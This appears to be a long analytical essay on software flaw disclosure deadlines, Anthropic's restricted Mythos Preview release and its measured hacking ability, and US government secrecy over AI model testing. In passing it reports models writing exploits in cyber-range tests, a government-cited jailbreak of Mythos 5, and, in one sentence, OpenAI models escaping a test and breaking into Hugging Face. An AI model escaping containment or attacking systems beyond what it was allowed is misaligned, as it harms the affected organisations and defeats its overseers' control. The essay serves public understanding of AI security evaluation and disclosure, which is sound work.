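The best-known deadlines come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Suppose the team reported a flaw in a calendar app on 1 March. Under the final form of its rules, which applied from 2021 until November 2026 (Google Project Zero, 2019), the maker would have 90 days, until 30 May, to release a patch (a corrected version of the code). If it released one on 20 April, Project Zero would publish the technical details on 20 May, giving users 30 days to install the patch. If there was no patch by 30 May, Project Zero would publish anyway, unless the maker had committed to releasing one within another 14 days. Many flaws also receive a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public database, so that everyone can refer to a flaw by the same name.

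An older form of coordinated disclosure had no deadline and let the maker decide when to publish a flaw. Google's researchers worked that way for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. A maker that controls the date has little reason to hurry, because its customers can't complain about a flaw they don't know about.

Secrecy also slows down companies that build on other companies' code. A chip maker may fix a flaw in its software months before a phone maker passes the fix on to phone owners. In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began a trial of early notices to shorten this delay. The team said it would publish the names of the maker and the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but hold back the technical details and anything else likely to help someone find the flaw (Willis, 2025). For example,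 the trial's list shows that Apple received a report about macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026 and has until 28 January 2027 (Google Project Zero, 2025).

Willis calls such a notice "an alert, not a blueprint". Every complicated program has flaws, so an attacker learns very little from hearing that Apple's software has another. But a company that depends on the affected code learns that a patch should be coming and can ask about it.

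### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

By July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws, and only 95 of them had become public without a patch. That is a good record, but the makers might have fixed many of the flaws within 90 days without a deadline. Project Zero also mentions one maker that became 40% faster over seven years and another that doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are only two companies out of dozens, and other changes over those seven years might explain the improvement in speed.

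Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, found that the average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. The deadline was 90 days throughout, so introducing it can't explain the fall. The largest recipients of reports didn't speed up much. If Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux had each kept their 2019 share of the reports, their joint average would have gone from 68 days to 62. About two-thirds of the overall improvement came from a mixed group of other companies and projects, whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. Schoen warns that Project Zero may have been looking at different products by 2021.

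*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) comes closer to measuring cause and effect. It found that publishing a flaw made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. If a maker has a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, the wait is 100 days on average, and at 2.5% it is 40. But the study measured the effect of publication itself, while a deadline works mostly through the threat of publication. Its data are also more than 15 years old.

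Repairs were slow when makers chose the date, so deadlines probably speed them up, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. Deadlines can also distort priorities. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers have handled its reports before reports that had no deadline, and the flaws left waiting may be more serious.

### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a general announcement of Mythos Preview, a technical post and a model report. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days.

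Anthropic gave two main reasons for holding the model back. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. It also didn't yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it wanted to try new ones on a less capable model first.

Most of the evidence is in the technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, working code that takes advantage of one. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, turned already patched flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects (programs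 whose code anyone can read), Mythos Preview took full control of ten up-to-date targets, a level that neither of the two older models reached.

Mythos Preview also found flaws that people had missed for decades. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which of a thousand runs would succeed, and all of them together cost just under $20,000. A reader who saw only the smaller figure would badly underestimate what an attacker would have to spend.

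Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because the software's makers had not yet patched them. It acknowledged that this made some of its claims hard to verify, and offered a partial remedy called a hash commitment. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to recover the document from its string or to make another document with the same string. Anthropic published the strings in April and promised to publish the corresponding documents after the flaws were repaired, no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw. Anyone could then run the function on a document and compare the result with the published string.

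A match shows that Anthropic had that exact document when the string appeared, so it can't have invented the discovery afterwards. The flaw may still turn out to be minor, or not real at all. Anthropic (2026) now keeps withdrawn commitments on its public dashboard and marks them as withdrawn, which makes it harder to drop the failures quietly. The dates are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a string first appeared.

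No such device exists for the model itself. Outsiders who doubt a released model's score can run their own tests, but only Anthropic, its partners and a few chosen testers could test Mythos Preview.

### Why a model is harder to disclose than a flaw

A software company can patch a flaw in its product, as Apple can with macOS, and once people have installed the patch, the details are mainly of interest to researchers. There is no such fix for the ability to find flaws. Carlini and colleagues write that they never specifically trained Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Every leading developer is trying to make the same improvements.

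Anthropic's lead was therefore short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as an early version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic released a modestly stronger successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June (limits on access to it came later). That was 63 days after the announcement, so a software maker that received a flaw report on the first day of Project Glasswing would still have had 27 days left on a 90-day deadline.

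Anthropic's warning that similar models would soon be widespread effectively gave everyone who runs a computer network a deadline to fix security flaws. Most of them had no access to the model or a list of their own flaws, and they weren't told when the deadline would fall.

The announcement also posed the kind of information hazard Bostrom sees in general ideas, because it showed attackers that using AI to write exploits was worth trying. The harm was probably small, since AI's progress at hacking was already public knowledge and attackers couldn't use this model. Defenders had more to gain from the news, because many still allowed weeks to install a patch, assuming that an expert needs days or weeks to write an exploit.

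### What outsiders found

The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model in two ways. The first was a set of puzzles in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, and that no model could solve any of them before April 2025.

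The second test used two cyber ranges. The first imitates a company network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on the second range, which imitates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

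With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A later version, used by Anthropic's partners, finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The rise from three to six could be luck, since two equally good versions that each succeed a little under half the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

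The institute's ranges had no active defenders and fewer defensive tools than many real networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Public checks like this are more valuable now that the US government's testing centre has stopped publishing its reports.

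In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combines about fifteen hacking tests, mostly of writing exploits, into a single index and compares each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, so it did in April what the trend would have predicted for November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

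The review also found that GPT-5.5 was roughly as good as the early version of Mythos Preview, which several testers had used, but not as good as the version that partners received in April. This cleared up a disagreement, since some people had argued that the two models were equally good. The difference didn't show up on older tests because both models scored close to the maximum. Such disagreements can easily start when a model report doesn't name the exact version tested.

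Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws entered in the public database was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given away up to $100 million in use of the model, so the increase could partly reflect more searching and doesn't show how much better the model is at finding flaws. To find out, someone would have to give the old and new models the same code and the same budget.

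The closest thing to such a comparison involved curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already scanned the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one was real, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Epoch AI suggests that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could. Curl may also have had hardly any flaws left, in which case even a far better model would have found little.

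In tests by the security company XBOW, which The Decoder summarised, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. However, an AI agent running on GPT-5.5 often did as well or better for less money when given more time, so Mythos Preview was not necessarily the best use of a defender's fixed budget. Epoch AI guesses that Mythos Preview's main practical advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter most.

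### Warning or advertisement

A developer that calls its own model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and customers pay for powerful models. The well-known security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that much of the press had repeated Anthropic's claims without question. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by the AI critic Marcus, quotes at length a sceptic who had the same complaint, that Anthropic was announcing a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate.

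Schneier goes further and writes that Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence, because XBOW found that Mythos missed fewer flaws. Schneier also doesn't address how well Mythos writes exploits, where the evidence of a jump is strongest.

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's adversarial testing around Project Glasswing, gave the company's answer. Graham said the point was to prepare for a world of such models, not to promote one, and predicted that "within a year, Mythos will probably look quite dumb" beside newer ones. Few companies talk about a new product that way, though the remark is also good publicity for Anthropic's next model.

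A warning can be true and still help sell the product, so Anthropic's motive is a poor guide to whether it exaggerated. Facts that would have turned out differently if it had exaggerated are more useful. The restricted release fits either explanation. It cost Anthropic sales, as a sincere precaution would, but it also made the model famous and gave dozens of large organisations a free trial, after which they would pay. The British institute's results are much better evidence, because a government tester would probably not have seen a complete 32-step attack if the ability had been mostly invented.

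Anthropic's claims about severity have held up less well. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had checked 198 of the model's flaw reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89%. If that held for the rest, they wrote, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved either rating.

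The maintainers disagreed with the model's severity ratings even more. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the model's and maintainers' ratings of flaws for which Anthropic had published both. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, and Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about which flaws matter. Still, both checks suggest that the model exaggerates severity, and Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview judges severity well looks too generous.

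Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger on the same site listed 202. In June, VulnCheck had noticed that the details of ten flaws were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline. Sloppy record-keeping could explain both problems. But in April Anthropic had asked people to accept its claims on the promise of later proof, so late or inconsistent records weaken its case even if every flaw is real.

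However, Anthropic also published numbers that made poor advertising. In May it disclosed that maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, and that some had asked it to slow down. The model really was much better at writing exploits, and the warning was justified. The claim that it had found thousands of serious flaws was weaker, and Anthropic should have said each time that the number was the model's own estimate.

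### How the press retold the results

News outlets reported the British test very differently. The Decoder said in its headline that Mythos had cleared all of the institute's attack simulations, though the article also gave the success rates. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, reported that the model's abilities were still uncertain, because the institute could not tell whether it could attack well-defended systems. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, whose full headline included a question about how worried readers should be, mentioned the expert-level puzzles and reported that German banks were consulting the authorities.

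All of this is accurate, and it could leave a reader either frightened or reassured. Short versions, including Anthropic's own, tend to omit the success rate and the lack of defenders. Anthropic's May update said that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both ranges "end to end", but not that it usually failed on one of them or that nobody was defending either. Anthropic could have given the main facts in one sentence by saying that the model completed the whole attack in six of ten tries on a practice network that nobody was defending.

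Some of the people who spread the news later had doubts. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and makes videos about AI risk, released an explainer video a few days after the announcement, which some critics thought too alarmist. The organisation's podcast host, Wiblin, answered them in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* by putting the odds that people had overstated the model's abilities at "50/50". In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argued that the model did not break the trend once its greater size was taken into account, but that it had crossed a threshold at which AI hacking became frightening. This position fits Epoch AI's findings fairly well.

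Most of what Anthropic published was for specialists. Ordinary readers could act on very little of it, apart from the advice to turn on automatic updates. The institute advised organisations to install updates, control who has access, and keep good logs. None of this advice was new, but it was more useful to a small business than the test scores.

### What defenders did with the notice

By late May, the partners had used their head start to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to their own and the model's estimates. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times the usual number of patches.

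Anthropic at first required partners to keep their findings confidential, which critics said left smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality at the start, according to Tech Brew. Financial regulators had been pressing in private for wider sharing, as The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports. In May, Anthropic let partners warn others if they followed responsible disclosure practices. US Representative Josh Gottheimer encouraged OpenAI and other rivals to take a similar approach, according to Quartz (2026).

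The partners' request is understandable, because no company wants others discussing its unfixed flaws. But it shows a weakness in giving the most information to large organisations that can help write the terms. Project Zero's early notices would have been a reasonable compromise, since they let dependent companies know that a patch is coming without revealing the flaw. Anthropic has instead widened access to its most capable models, and since October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels.

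Repairs to open-source software have gone much more slowly. The May figures below come from a chart that The Decoder described, and the November ones from Anthropic's dashboard, which now includes flaws found by other Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
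| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some unreviewed reports are wrong. Anthropic says that delays now occur at every stage after discovery, because people have to confirm each flaw, write the report, and design and test the patch. Many of those who write patches are volunteers.

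Even so, Anthropic and Project Zero decided in November to give makers less time. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days after a patch and will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027.

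This looks like the wrong response to a backlog. Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unfixed flaw did little harm, because there were few such cases and turning a report into an attack took a lot of skill. AI has weakened both reasons. The new argument is that secrecy protects users less than it did, because an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw independently. If attackers have a 0.2% chance of finding a particular flaw on any given day, the chance that they find it within 90 days is 1 − 0.998^90, or about 16%. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, they have a 60% chance of finding it within 90 days and a 26% chance within 30.

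A shorter deadline therefore helps if makers can meet it. If they can't, publication on day 30 reveals the flaw to every attacker who hadn't found it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that the makers Project Zero consulted worried about this, and that some might stop trying. Anthropic seems to have similar doubts about its present deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the company is currently giving maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws already past the 90-day limit.

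The older evidence that deadlines work may not settle the matter, because it comes from a time when there were far fewer reports. Project Zero sent makers 376 reports in the three years to 2021, many of them to some of the richest companies. Anthropic sent more than 5,000 in about a year, all to open-source projects. It promises to suggest a patch where it can and to try to agree on a manageable pace with each project before sending a large batch. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who responded to Project Zero's new policy by warning that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

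## The US testing centre that stopped publishing

The US government also tests AI models, through a small office in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the office's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

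The centre cannot make a company hand over a model or keep one off the market. Developers take part voluntarily, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. Even so, developers have given it a lot of access. In May 2026, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

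The public has seen little of this work. The agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the centre access did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The detailed reports the centre published in 2025 and 2026 were mainly about Chinese models. One compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (CADE, *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*). Another, from May 2026, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

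### What one assessment contained

GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers in 21 pages what the model can do, how easily an attacker can hijack it, and how well its safeguards work. Testers gave the model nine sets of capability tasks. These are its scores on four of them, in per cent, beside those of three American models.

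| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Write exploits for known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix problems in well-known open-source projects | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

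The first three tests are public, but the centre keeps PortBench private. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 12 points. On PortBench it trails by 19, and the centre found it significantly weaker on that test than even the older Opus 4.6. The two tests measure different skills, so contamination may not fully explain the wider gap on PortBench. Still, this is a good example of what a government tester can add by keeping the questions secret and publishing the score.

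To combine the tests, the centre gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then scales the scores so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better should solve it about 91% of the time. A single ability score is convenient for drawing trend lines, but it hides differences in what models are good at. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview at hacking puzzles but much worse at writing exploits.

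The safeguard results are probably the most useful to a business considering GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that had no obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The centre published that comparison but not the questions.

Specialists get much of the method, including the computing budget, the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on. In the capability tests, the American models ran without their outer filters but could still refuse because of their training, so their scores may be a little low. But the scores are compared only with those of other models, so a reader can't tell whether 21.4% on ExploitBench is more than a novice could score or much less than a professional would.

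For everyone else, the summary describes GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, an American model from February 2026. That is a much better way to express a result on a 400-point scale, because most people can understand "about four months behind". But a hospital can't learn from it what a four-month difference means for its network, or what to do about it.

### The deleted announcement and the order to stop

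On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. By 11 May the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department gave no reason. The text is still available because a press-release service had carried it, so the deletion kept nothing secret and drew attention to the agreements.

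President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on AI security, on 2 June. It gives security agencies and the Treasury 60 days to set up two things. The first is a classified benchmarking process to assess models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The second is a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and help choose those partners. The order does not classify this framework, and it rules out using any of these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

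A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. The story, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, adds that the White House had ordered the deletion in May and that the centre was still testing models internally. All of these claims come from unnamed people. In its quoted reply, the White House praised Cairncross but didn't address the instruction.

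Ted Budd, a Republican senator, responded to the reports by writing to Cairncross on 30 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that the centre's work had warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models and helped outside researchers build better tests.

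The reported halt was much broader than the order seems to require. The order classifies only the tests of hacking ability, but the instruction covered the centre's model assessments in general. There is no reason in the order to delay a report on biology safeguards, for example.

### Two reports that came out anyway

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. The centre finished its assessment of the model on 8 July and published it on 17 July, according to CAISI (2026). So the best example of the centre's public work appeared more than five weeks after the reported order to stop. On 23 July the centre and the British AI Security Institute jointly published another assessment, of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

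Either the halt did not apply to Chinese models, or officials made exceptions or had relaxed it by then. No comparable report on an American model seems to have followed. One innocent explanation for the difference is that the centre can download an open-weight model without asking anyone, while an American company that lends it an unreleased model will expect discretion. The administration had also told the centre, in its 2025 AI Action Plan, to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

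The security argument doesn't explain the difference well. Attackers can download GLM-5.2, which they couldn't do with Mythos Preview, and strip out its safeguards. They also now know that the US government rates it as probably the best open-weight model for hacking. If officials had mainly worried about drawing attackers' attention to dangerous models, they would have had more reason to hold back the report on the Chinese model than one on a closed American model. I think publishing it was still right, because businesses needed the warning, but the same reasoning applies to American models that businesses use.

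To show how far behind GLM-5.2 was, the centre's report on it also named three American models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and gave their scores, including hacking scores with filters off. The text of UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published six days later, compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. In the 32-step attack on a company network that the British institute had used to test Mythos Preview, those models completed 28.5 steps on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts.

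GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also differs slightly between the two reports, from 21.4% in the first to 24% in the second. A different set-up could explain this, but the second report doesn't mention the change.

Neither report covers whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, a subject the AI Action Plan had specifically asked for. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary about this in August, citing press reports that the centre had stopped publishing such findings (Khanna 2026). Attackers couldn't use these findings to break into computer networks, so the need to protect networks can't explain the omission. A shortage of staff might explain it, or a wish not to provoke Beijing.

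### Eighteen days without Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The government published even less evidence for its most drastic decision about an AI model. On 12 June, three days after launching Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to them for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

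A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish it. Five Democrats wrote in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter that the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the limits on both models on 30 June. They also wrote that the concern was later described as a narrow "jailbreak" (a way of getting past a model's safeguards), but did not say who described it that way. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that, as it understood the matter, the government believed it had learned of a bypass method.

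If the concern was a jailbreak, there was good reason to keep the method secret until Anthropic had dealt with it, as with an unpatched software flaw. But the department could still have said in June what kind of problem it had in mind, how serious it considered the problem, and what Anthropic had to do before the models could return. After 30 June, it could have explained what had changed.

The centre's tests might not have answered those questions. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before the suspension, but that its findings had little influence on the decision, which was shaped by rival presidential advisers. If so, the published results would have shown the public how capable the model was, but not the real reasons for the decision.

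### A rulebook that nobody could photograph

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready by its deadline two days earlier, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official added that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, three unnamed people told Axios that the White House had no plans to release the document, as reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

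Officials went through the evaluation framework that day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to unnamed sources cited in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios later reported that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies involved have been working largely from memory.

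Outsiders' knowledge of the contents also comes from unnamed people. They told Axios that the framework covers closed models, but not open ones, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies would carry out the 30-day review. During that time, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. In September, sources added that the framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, although OpenAI's models had escaped a test in July and broken into another company, Hugging Face.

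The five Democratic senators had asked on 3 August what the standards and legal basis were and which officials were responsible. They also asked for a way for companies to contest a decision. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. An unclassified document with a classified annex if needed would also suit the framework itself.

The senators' case is weaker where they warn that unpredictable restrictions drive customers to Chinese models. They note that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, but they don't name the lab. If they mean Z.ai, its release of GLM-5.2 four days after the suspension could have raised the price on its own.

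### Thirty records, all withheld

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers can use them, without outside oversight. Protect Democracy is assuming that the process works as if it were compulsory. It is voluntary under the order, but after what happened in June, a company may not feel free to decline.

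On 30 October the government refused to release anything. It did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The details come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small news site's account of the government's letter and its index of the withheld records. There were 30 records, with 60 pages in all:

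- the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, from May
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in total, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before release

The government cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations as its reasons for withholding the framework. The last reason fits the draft order better than the framework, which was a finished document that officials had already shown to companies.

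The national security claim is also questionable, because that exemption applies only to properly classified information. The June order did not classify the framework, and the White House official's remark in August suggested that it was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or the remark may have been a general one. The government told Protect Democracy that it could not safely release a single sentence of the seven pages, which would be surprising even if the framework is classified.

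Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in early November. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. By early December there was no sign that any of this had changed. The Kimi K3 assessment, last updated on 12 August, appears to be the centre's latest.

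### What security can justify

Officials have said little in public about why secrecy is necessary, so the best argument for it comes from a columnist at Semafor. The columnist accepts that secret tests don't inspire confidence, but argues that their real purpose is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do. That knowledge could be useful for both cyberattack and cyberdefence, and a government would want to keep it private anyway. For example, if the NSA learned in March that a model due out in April could break into a common type of router, the agency could secure the government's routers before the release. Announcing the result would give other countries the same month to prepare, and perhaps to attack.

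This is a serious argument, but it applies very unevenly to the four kinds of information that the government is withholding.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test items. A classified test might imitate a real military network, and an enemy who saw its tasks would learn where the government thinks that network is weak. Contamination is another reason to keep the questions private. Few critics object to keeping them secret. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that evaluators should not share anything that could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

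The argument for keeping scores secret holds only for a limited time. Before a model's release, only a few people can measure what it can do, so the government's head start has some value. Once the model is on sale, foreign governments can test it themselves, the developer has usually published its own results, and the British institute may have too. By then, keeping an ordinary ExploitBench score secret protects little, and the centre published several in July. A score on a test of a secret government system could stay classified for longer.

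The argument for secrecy is weakest for the criteria. In the bicycle example, nobody could learn to repair a bicycle from a rule that the government will review any model that repairs bicycles better than half of professional mechanics. Londoño sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model. A developer might train a model to score just under a published threshold, which is a fair reason to keep the exact number secret, but not the kinds of ability that count. If the framework doesn't define its main terms, there is no definition to keep secret. The Semafor columnist partly concedes this, writing that "there isn’t a ball to hide yet".

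The case for withholding the identity of participants is harder to judge, because "participants" covers both the developers that submit models and the trusted partners. Reporters have already named several developers that attended the August meeting, and it is difficult to see what an attacker would gain from a full list. But a list of trusted partners with early access to a powerful hacking model would help anyone who wanted to steal that access, much as a searchable list of the worst chemical plants would help someone choosing a target. The government adds that it drew the partners' names from companies' confidential customer lists. However, Anthropic published the names of Project Glasswing's main partners in April, so secrecy can't be essential in every case.

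### Favouritism and trust

Critics with different politics worry that secret criteria make favouritism easy. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". It also quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules and complains that only tech companies know what is in the rulebook. Smaller labs fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, and makers of open models can't tell whether they could apply.

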